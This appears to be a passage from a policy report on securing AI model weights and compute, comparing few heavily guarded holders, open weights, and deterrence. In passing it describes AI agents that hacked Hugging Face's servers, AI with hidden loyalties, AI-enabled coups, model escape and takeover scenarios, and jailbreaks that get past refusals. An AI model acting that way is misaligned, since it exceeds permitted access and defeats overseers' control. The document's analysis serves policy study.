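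These thefts are profitable because a careless customer may not look at the bill for weeks. Companies that host other people's models are also exposed to break-ins. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into servers at Hugging Face (CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

Whether someone could use a large AI cluster unnoticed depends on how much of it they use. Suppose a cluster has 200,000 processors, each renting for $2 an hour and drawing a kilowatt of power. A thief who took 1% of them would have 2,000 processors, worth about $35 million a year in rent. They would draw 2 megawatts, which could easily go unnoticed among the normal changes in power use at a site that draws 200 megawatts or more. Over a year, the thief would get as much computing as the whole cluster provides in just under four days.

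The owner could catch even this thief by comparing what each processor is doing with a list of approved jobs, but not every owner watches that closely. A commentary on Anthropic's account of its risks, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that one form of the company's monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters. A small theft by an insider could therefore go unnoticed for some time. The owner would notice a thief who took half the cluster, because the owner's work would slow or stop.

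A state has little reason to do either. It could rent 2,000 processors for the same $35 million, perhaps through a front company, without wasting its access to a frontier cluster. The exception is a state that wants to run the owner's secret model, which it can't rent. This suggests that owners can currently keep control of their largest clusters more easily than they can keep the weights secret. Eckersley and Sandberg's first conditional, about property rights in processor time, then counts in favour of safety, though software secrecy is much less certain.

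### How far the companies have got

At the time of RAND's 2024 report, the AI companies' safety policies promised more security for more dangerous models but gave no concrete plans. In 2025 Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in its own framework and recommended roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues consider nearing that point a main reason for a company to adopt SL5. OpenAI's framework tied its security requirements to its own capability levels. Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights in May 2025 but did not claim it would stop the most sophisticated insiders.

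Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its protections were not enough against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods. Anthropic added that it didn't believe any leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. The company has an interest in saying that its competitors are no better, but it also has an obvious reason not to exaggerate its own weakness.

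The Financial Times has since reported that security assessments placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at SL3 or slightly below. The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, agreed on the record that neither was fully at SL3. If so, both are at least one level below what RAND thinks would stop a state's standard operations, and at least two below what it thinks would stop a state's best operations.

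Outsiders have few ways to check such claims. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would publish a risk report covering its security controls every three to six months, but the company writes these reports itself. Common standards would help inspectors, and some are being developed. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 specific measures. The US standards agency published a draft analysis of AI data centre security in July (Guo and Tomlinson 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*), and the SL3 and SL5 proposals were on the agenda of its workshop that month (NIST 2026).

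RAND thinks a company could put its 262 measures in place within six to twelve months. If that is right, a company still below SL3 has chosen other priorities. Anne Neuberger, a former senior US security official, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that someone should require them to. But SL5 depends partly on chips that companies can't yet buy and on information about spies that only governments have.

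Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, say that AI companies face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone". Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could gain from their recommendations, but RAND's study and Anthropic's admission support the same conclusion. Very probably, no private AI company could now keep its weights from a leading state that made stealing them a top priority. No theft of weights has been publicly confirmed, but that is weak evidence that companies could prevent one, because most sophisticated intrusions go undiscovered for years.

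That could change by the end of the decade, first for finished models at isolated sites and later, if at all, for models that serve the public. But SL5 is a defence against foreign states that have to work in secret. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights if their own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

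## The case for a few heavily guarded holders

If no private company can now keep its model weights from a determined state, one response is to leave fewer places where a thief could find them. The argument goes as follows:

1. Some computing systems would be very dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. Ordinary commercial security can't stop the most capable thieves from taking them.
3. Stronger security could stop those thieves, but only a few sites can afford it.
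4. Therefore, only a few sites should hold such systems.

The argument works only if computers are insecure enough that a state's hackers can break into ordinary holders' systems, but secure enough that they can't break into heavily guarded ones. If thieves could also get into the best-guarded site, closing the others wouldn't prevent theft. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the few holders wouldn't misuse the computing power themselves.

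### Aschenbrenner's proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published online in June 2024. He thought companies might build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, by about 2027, and *superintelligence*, AI much smarter than people, soon afterwards. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he says the secrets behind AGI will be the most important defence secrets the United States has, and complains that AI companies guard them with only the security of an ordinary startup.

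He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. China could run many copies of it to improve its own AI, and the American lead would disappear. A country that is a year or two ahead can spend six months making its systems safe, but one that is only a month or two ahead can't.

He wanted to protect the companies' research methods as well as their weights, starting with the methods, because researchers were already developing those that would lead to AGI. He estimated that stealing them could help China as much as a tenfold or greater increase in computing power. Thousands of employees had access to such secrets, though he thought only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

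Many of his proposed measures, such as guarded rooms for researchers and approval for any code they run, resemble those RAND lists for its top security level. He would also monitor researchers constantly and restrict their freedom to leave, and have the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, keep trying to break in. Data centres that only run finished models would need the same protection as those that train them.

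Aschenbrenner thought private companies could probably stop ordinary industrial spies, since trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal AGI weights if this were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability down to single digits. Governments can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on their own spies' knowledge. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, but RAND also thought companies would need government help against the most capable states.

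He also replied to companies that say security would slow them down. If strict security makes research 10% slower, a company that adopts it alone falls behind its rivals. But if every American company adopts it, they all slow down equally, and the country keeps 90% of its speed instead of letting China take everything. This is a good argument for a common rule, although the rule wouldn't have to reduce the number of companies.

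In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. It might be a joint venture between the state, AI companies and cloud providers, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. Companies would sell civilian versions once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing built an airliner with technology from its bombers. He said he wasn't confident the government would be competent, but he considered the alternatives worse.

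Aschenbrenner's political forecast has not come true so far. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that there had been no merger of AI companies and no government project by May 2026, though some of the deadlines had not yet passed. Aschenbrenner went on to run an AI investment fund (Fortune, 2025), so he probably gains when governments and companies spend more on AI.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that the essay helps to create the danger it predicts, because treating AI as a matter of national survival encourages states to act as if it were. The premises may still be true, but acting on them carries a further risk. A secret American project might convince China that it had to steal or sabotage the result, which would raise *v*, the value of a successful attack.

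### Projects, orders and licences

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, including former government hackers and data-centre builders, and warns that a national superintelligence project would be hard to set up and secure. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, prefers export controls and closer cooperation between government and industry, with nationalisation if necessary. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project.

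The US government has chosen a looser approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release frontier models widely. The order requires no licence, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), but Mondaq reports that it lets the government help choose which "trusted partners" get a model early. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system, under a framework that the government had not published.

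The government can also use export controls. In June it told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone to make sure it complied (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, Bloomberg, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer that depends on foreign customers and staff may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request from a government with such powers.

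State laws are more explicit about security. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* explains that Illinois will require large developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. Independent auditors will check compliance each year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, which also reports that Congress had not yet passed any of the mandatory federal rules before it. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts New York's maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

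These laws may make companies guard their models better, but they don't limit how many companies may have one. A draft federal bill from Anthropic wouldn't either. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it might soon cause over $1 billion of damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

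### Restricted release

A company can also keep the weights to itself and let only selected customers use the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing because of the model's skill at hacking. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). By June about 200 organisations had access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

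Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a general release would need safeguards against misuse that, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built. On 9 June Anthropic nevertheless released a new model to the public as Fable 5 and, without some of its safeguards, to selected defenders as Mythos 5 (Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*). In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals.

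OpenAI followed a similar policy with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra broadly in September, but at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cyber functions, and planned to admit more defenders later. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also sees sales of AI for defence against hackers as a crucial source of revenue, so safety is not its only reason to give defenders special access.

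Restricted release mainly delays wider access to powerful models. Only two months separated the announcement of Mythos Preview from the public release of Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class. Open models such as GLM 5.3 were building attacks on Firefox by the autumn. Two months is still long enough to fix many flaws, if maintainers can keep up.

The restrictions also fail sometimes. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards should catch some of these people, but the public version still gives strangers access to part of the dangerous ability, even though they never hold the weights.

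Restricted release does not necessarily keep the weights in one place either. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each provider runs the model in its own data centres, which seems likely, Anthropic has at least four sets of computers to protect.

### One holder, three or twenty

A simple illustration shows why fewer holders might be safer. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its model to a thief in any year, and that these chances are independent. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one theft is

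1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 5% for one holder, 14% for three and 64% for twenty. If all of them hold equally dangerous models, one theft is enough to put such a model in the wrong hands. The 5% is only an assumption, though it falls within the single digits that Aschenbrenner's expert thought a government project might achieve.

The chances are not really independent, because the holders use much of the same software and hardware. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that thieves use a shared flaw to rob every holder, and that the rest of each holder's 5% risk is its own. The formula becomes

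1 − 0.97 × (0.95/0.97)ⁿ.

| Holders | Chance of a theft, all risks independent | Chance of a theft, 3% risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |

If the whole risk were common to all holders, the chance of a theft would be 5% however many holders there were, so neither closing sites nor adding them would change it.

A single holder would also attract more attackers. A state that divides its hackers among twenty targets could send them all to one. If this meant twenty times as many attempts, each as likely to succeed as before, the single holder would face a 64% chance of theft, the same as the chance of at least one theft among twenty holders in the independent case. The defenders could also pool their money and best staff, so concentration helps only if pooling benefits defenders more than attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that extra investment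 eventually favours the defender gives some reason to expect this where attackers exploit software flaws, but it is little evidence about bribery.

Even a single holder with a 5% risk of theft each year has a 40% chance of a theft within ten years. If a model stays dangerous for only two years before defences catch up, the chance of a theft in that time is about 10%. Concentration is therefore better for protecting a temporary lead than for keeping a secret permanently.

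### Breaches and insiders

The risk of theft favours having few sites, though more than one because of the risk of sabotage. Critics say that if there is only one holder, a single breach loses everything. A thief would also need only one breach if twenty holders had similar models, but the objection is stronger for sabotage. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe, and a country with one large cluster could lose it in a single attack. If three sites each had an independent 5% chance of being destroyed in a year, the chance of losing all three that year would be 1 in 8,000.

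Insiders remain a problem however few holders there are. A small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They apparently didn't use the model for hacking, and they didn't take the weights. But if one of the most restricted models in the world had unauthorised users on its first day, limiting the number of authorised users is not enough.

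Aschenbrenner proposes vetting the few people who need a secret, separating them into groups and watching them closely. This should help, and it is easier with dozens of people than with thousands. But he acknowledges that the government's security record is not perfect, and his examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. A foreign spy could learn a good deal from those files about whom to approach.

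### Secrecy and mistakes

Aschenbrenner uses a story from the Second World War to defend secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. The Germans had no published result to check his measurement against, so they turned to heavy water, and their project never recovered.

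The story also shows a danger of secrecy. If the people inside a guarded project misjudge whether their own AI is safe, nobody outside may know enough to correct them. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that strict security can also slow the research that might reveal the mistake.

Supporters can reply that a secret project can still admit outside reviewers with security clearances. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to oversee the project and the Senate to confirm its leading officials, whereas the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president. Outside review would help if the reviewers were independent and could publish at least their conclusions. However, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the classified tests and thresholds in the executive order of June 2026 may limit transparency and may let the government change the scope of its reviews without telling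 the public.

### Concentrated power

The people in charge of a guarded system could also misuse it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who are largely the people a national project would put in charge.

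Even dictators currently need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. AI that surpasses human experts in planning, weapons development and hacking could do much of the work these people do. Leaders might make it loyal to them alone, or someone might give it a secret loyalty that testers fail to detect. Davidson and colleagues also treat exclusive access as a danger in itself, both when one project is far ahead of the others and when a few people inside it control its most capable systems. Having fewer holders makes it more likely that one project will be far ahead.

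Aschenbrenner shares part of this worry. He thinks it plausible that the head of a private AI company could overthrow the US government, and he prefers government control because elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the armed forces. But he notes that a company head might not need employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose soldiers and officials were mostly machines would not need people's cooperation either. The checks he prefers therefore weaken as the AI they are supposed to control becomes more capable.

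Keeping the weights at one site doesn't require giving one person authority over them. Several institutions, perhaps in allied countries, could each have a veto over how the site uses its AI. Aschenbrenner suggests a coalition of democracies partly to divide authority in this way. This seems better than control by one company or one president, provided the institutions can check what the site is doing and no one can remove their vetoes with a single order.

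Concentrated control allows abuses smaller than a coup. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. The government can also pressure a holder. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* recounts how, after negotiations with Anthropic broke down in February 2026, Trump banned federal use of Claude and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A judge blocked the ban as retaliation for protected speech, but an appeals court later sided with the military. When the government's June order took two of Anthropic's models offline, customers could switch to its competitors, but they would have had no alternative if Anthropic had been the only holder.

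### If computers can be made secure

If strong security became cheap, many sites could afford it, and the risk of theft would no longer justify limiting the number of holders. If it became possible but stayed expensive, the argument for limiting holders would be strongest, because only a few sites could protect their models. RAND's proposed isolated sites for running finished models would fit this second scenario.

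The case for restricting who may use a model would partly hold even if security were cheap, because a customer can misuse a model without stealing it. Better software would make models that can hack less dangerous, since they would find fewer flaws to exploit, but it would do little about models that help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* cites the model's abilities in both biology and hacking as reasons to offer it only to vetted organisations.

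Secure computers would also make concentrated power more durable. Today, a company or government that tries to keep a powerful AI to itself has to worry that a rival will steal it or an employee will leak it. If theft and leaks were impossible, whoever controlled the only such system could keep it to themselves for as long as they liked.

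## The case for open and widely held systems

Some people want powerful AI to have many holders instead of a few because they worry that a single holder could keep it to itself indefinitely. Others favour openness because they think nobody can keep such a system secret for long, so closing it only keeps it from people who follow the rules. The two groups reach the same conclusion from opposite views on whether computers can be secured.

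### Code, weights and access

A developer can publish *source code*, the program that people wrote, for anyone to read and correct. It can publish a model's *weights*, which anyone can then download, run privately and change. Or it can keep the weights and offer *access*, which lets many people use the model only on the developer's terms.

An argument for one of these is often a poor argument for another. The familiar claim that many readers will find the flaws, for example, applies mainly to code. Anyone who reads the web server's code can spot the missing bounds check, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can find a secret loyalty just by reading them. Researchers can still learn from experiments on the weights, and according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, some safety research needs the weights, including some of AISI's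 own.

A hospital that wants help finding flaws in its software needs only access to a model, but a country that fears being cut off needs its weights. A developer can change or withdraw a service, as Anthropic did for every Fable 5 customer in June 2026.

### Many holders with secure machines

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) is a simplified version of a book Duettmann wrote with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson. They accept that the spread of powerful technology could threaten civilisation's existence. But the Foresight Institute, the non-profit behind the book, also counts authoritarian attempts at control among the dangers. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson would rather improve how people, and eventually AIs, cooperate voluntarily.

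One reason supporters give for keeping systems open and widely held is that nobody knows enough to plan for everyone. Foresight Institute's *What to Expect From This Game* explains that each person or organisation plans mostly without knowing what the others intend, and that institutions help by signalling what would be useful to do. A single project that controlled most of the world's AI would have to replace many of those signals with its own guesses.

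This kind of cooperation depends on secure computers. Suppose a hospital has patient records and a company has a model that could learn from them, but neither will share what it has with the other. If both can rely on a machine to run the model on the records and release only the agreed result, they can work together and stay independent. If the machine's owner can see the records or the model, they need a third party that they both trust with both, and power begins to concentrate again. Miller has spent much of his career on capability-based security, the principle behind CHERI.

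This approach is weakest against people who don't want to cooperate, because secure contracts don't stop someone from releasing a pathogen. The book proposes physical enforcement against such dangers, which again raises the question of who controls the enforcers.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar programme that he calls "d/acc". *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) expands the name as decentralised, democratic and differentiated defensive acceleration. The idea is to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them.

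*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has one ending in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit air filters and virus sensors in our buildings.

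Buterin also thinks computer security will eventually favour defenders strongly. He argues that if good tools for finding flaws and proving code correct are openly available, developers will use them to remove flaws before release. He expects flaws to remain where people can't say exactly what they want, and in unimportant software where companies would rather add features. He doesn't think either exception covers the systems that keep people alive. His main evidence, a trend in flaws per thousand lines of code that an AI research tool compiled for him, is weak, and he admits to being more optimistic than most experts.

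If he is right, defence becomes unrealistic mainly when one party gets far ahead of everyone else, so spreading the technology makes people safer. He still wants superintelligence to arrive later, and doesn't think faster progress at the frontier becomes good because the developer publishes its work.

The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth speeds up, a small lead widens. If capability doubles every *d* months, a system with a lead of *L* months is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead makes a system twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

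Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that hostility to open source becomes riskier on this view, but feared that defenders six months behind would lose. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, though he expected that a careful company would fall further behind than that while making its AI trustworthy. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that a six-month gap seems tolerable, because an AI would need years to build the physical means of taking over. His argument works for factories and weapons, but is much weaker for hacking, where an attack may take only days.

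Abram Demski argued that even thousands of AI companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data, so the models might share the same faults. Many holders can check one another only if they don't all fail in the same way.

This argument for openness depends on owners being able to keep control of their processors and of the systems that protect them, as does Eckersley and Sandberg's first conditional. The argument could still hold if nobody could keep weights secret.

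### If secrets leak to the best thieves

Suppose instead that no company can keep its weights from a determined state. Anthropic's own admission about its security suggests this is true today. A state that steals a model will probably use it quietly. If the weights stay closed, the developer, its government and the most skilled thieves will have the model, while universities, small companies and small countries go without. Publishing the weights would at least give those groups the same model the thieves have.

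A model may also leak through distillation, when a rival trains another model on its answers. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at Graphistry, a firm that tested the open Chinese model GLM-5.2, suggest that it may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If this is true, two closed models helped produce an open one, but the claim is unproven, and GLM-5.2's maker, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios.

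The risk of theft is only a limited argument for open models, because closing a model can still keep it from people who are unable to steal it. Suppose five states could steal a model, and a thousand criminal groups could not but would use it if they had it. Closing the model would keep it from the criminal groups, though not from the states. The value of this depends on the danger. Defenders can use a hacking model to repair their software, but there is no comparable fix that protects the public from a new pathogen within days.

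Eckersley and Sandberg reached the opposite conclusion, that openness may make an insecure world more dangerous. A supporter of publishing can reply that thieves skilled enough to capture large numbers of machines would have stolen the software anyway. That is a fair point about states, but many criminals can hijack 10,000 badly maintained computers and couldn't steal anything from a frontier AI company. Those criminals gain the most from publication.

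The leak argument therefore holds only if security is weak enough that weights are hard to keep secret, since otherwise keeping them closed would work. But security must also be strong enough that defenders can protect their own machines with the published tools, since otherwise publication would mostly help attackers.

### Does openness help attackers or defenders?

Ross Anderson's 2002 theorem on source code, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, holds that opening a system makes flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find, and that the two effects cancel in the long run.

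Suppose each test has a small chance *Eᵢ* of revealing flaw *i*, so that the flaw survives *t* tests with probability of about e^(−*Eᵢt*). The chance that the next test reveals some remaining flaw is then approximately

*E*(*t*) = Σ *Eᵢ* e^(−*Eᵢt*) ≈ *K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. The approximation holds for large programs with flaws of many different degrees of obscurity, because testing removes the easy ones and leaves ever harder ones.

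Now hide the source code, so that each test is λ times less likely to reveal any given flaw. The testers' *t* tests do only as much good as *t*/λ tests with the source. An attacker who had the source would then find flaws at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. But the attacker doesn't have it either, which divides the rate by λ:

(1/λ) × λ*K*/*t* = *K*/*t*.

For example, if *K* is 1 and the testers work for 10,000 hours with open source, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If closing the source makes searching five times harder, the testers' work is equivalent to only 2,000 hours of testing with open source. An attacker who has the source could then find a flaw in 2,000 hours, but one without it still needs 10,000.

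A company can avoid this result by testing with the source code and hiding it from everyone else. Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear, because tens of thousands of outside users would do far more testing than a few dozen employees. AI may have changed that, because a rich company can now run thousands of copies of a model on its private code, although this helps less as attackers' models get better at reading machine instructions.

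The theorem also assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. It therefore doesn't apply to a small verified kernel. Anderson was more interested in how real systems depart from this ideal, and he never claimed that open and closed systems are equally safe in practice.

In practice, several factors favour openness. Programmers may take more care when strangers will read their work. A closed vendor can also ignore its flaws. When Anderson's team gave one vendor notice before publication, it spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame. Obscurity can also hide a whole family of related flaws. For about 20 years, banks protected cash card PINs with special processors that few outsiders examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the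 technology became largely ineffective.

Other departures favour closed systems. Open code shows attackers which parts are new, and most flaws are in new code. Volunteers tend to fix what annoys them, so an enemy government may pay more attention than they do to a dull component such as a smartcard driver. The most important departure is delay in fixing flaws. Anderson thought most network attacks at the time might exploit published flaws that already had patches. The exploits that GLM 5.3 built from Firefox's public code changes in 2026 show that the problem remains.

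Restricting a product can also create attackers. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could not get it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption.

None of this settles whether to publish a model's weights. Anderson's theorem compares two ways of looking for flaws in one program, whereas publishing a hacking model makes it easier to look for flaws in every program. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that the designer of a cipher should assume the enemy knows how the system works. His rule is a good reason to publish the design of the security system that guards a model, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the weights which that system protects.

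### How long a closed lead lasts

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one it was catching up with.

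Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers train harder for the public ones. And companies don't always release their best models, so the comparison may miss them.

AISI looked only at hacking. Its results imply that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, lagged by four months on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI found for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, or assuming that open models would soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

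The US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2's general ability with that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and its hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
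| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking, long attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates agree well enough to show that keeping weights closed currently delays comparable open models by months rather than years. Closure may still be worthwhile, since a few months can be valuable. The lag also depends on whether companies keep giving their models away. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service, although the company had published the weights of many earlier Qwen models. If the other leading Chinese developers did the same, the lag could grow quickly.

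### Objections to publishing weights

The most serious objection is that nobody can recall weights once they are public. A company can correct a closed model's mistakes or switch it off, but copies of an open one stay on private machines for good. Some supporters value this permanence because no company or government can take the model away from them. It is still a good reason to release weights slowly. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights while it finished its safety work. The weights were public by October, so the delay lasted a couple of months at most. That is enough time to find some problems, but nobody can fix every copy when others turn up later.

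Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. AISI hardly needed to do this when it tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because the model refused hacking tasks only occasionally, and the testers then simply asked again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison.

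Supporters of open weights can reply that safeguards also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, leading American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). This is the best practical example in favour of open weights. Special access to a closed model could have worked too, but only if somebody had approved Hugging Face before the attack.

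Defenders also need time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for bugs, which helps maintainers find flaws but not repair them. The maintainers' backlog of flaws found by Anthropic's models grew between May and November 2026. That period is about as long as the open models' lag, so the present lag is too short for this software. A longer lag would help only if maintainers got more people or better tools for repairs.

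Supporters can answer that a developer in another country may publish a similar model anyway. That is a reason to prepare for open models, but not for every developer to hurry to release one. A law that tried to slow all developers down would have to cover open models too. thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks from AI. That seems right, though a law could restrict only models with particular dangerous abilities.

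Finally, wide holding creates more sites to defend. The calculation for one, three and twenty holders showed how quickly the chance of a theft can grow, but it applies only when the weights are secret, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. Twenty companies that each guard a similar secret model combine the drawbacks of wide holding and secrecy, because a thief has twenty chances to steal one and the public still has no copy.

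Publishing the weights doesn't protect the processors that run them. A small owner has less computing power to lose than the operator of a large cluster, but probably also has worse security, and a flaw in a popular open program could let one attacker take over thousands of sites. If most owners can't protect their machines even with the same tools as their attackers, openness won't make them safe, and they have to hope that attackers have some other reason to leave them alone.

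## The case for deterrence, verification or restraint when nobody can be secure

If owners can't keep a determined state out of their machines, governments might use that weakness to deter one another. They might also agree on limits that inspectors can check, or choose not to build the most dangerous systems for now. People who favour these approaches expect insecurity to last, though each approach still requires some things to be secure.

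### Mutual sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They took the name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

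1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and might even disarm their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't.
3. They could sabotage the project, because it would need huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with poor security.
4. They would therefore sabotage it before it succeeded, starting with covert attacks and moving up to missiles if those failed.
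5. Expecting this, no state would make the attempt.

They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. This could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, so even allies would have reason to object.

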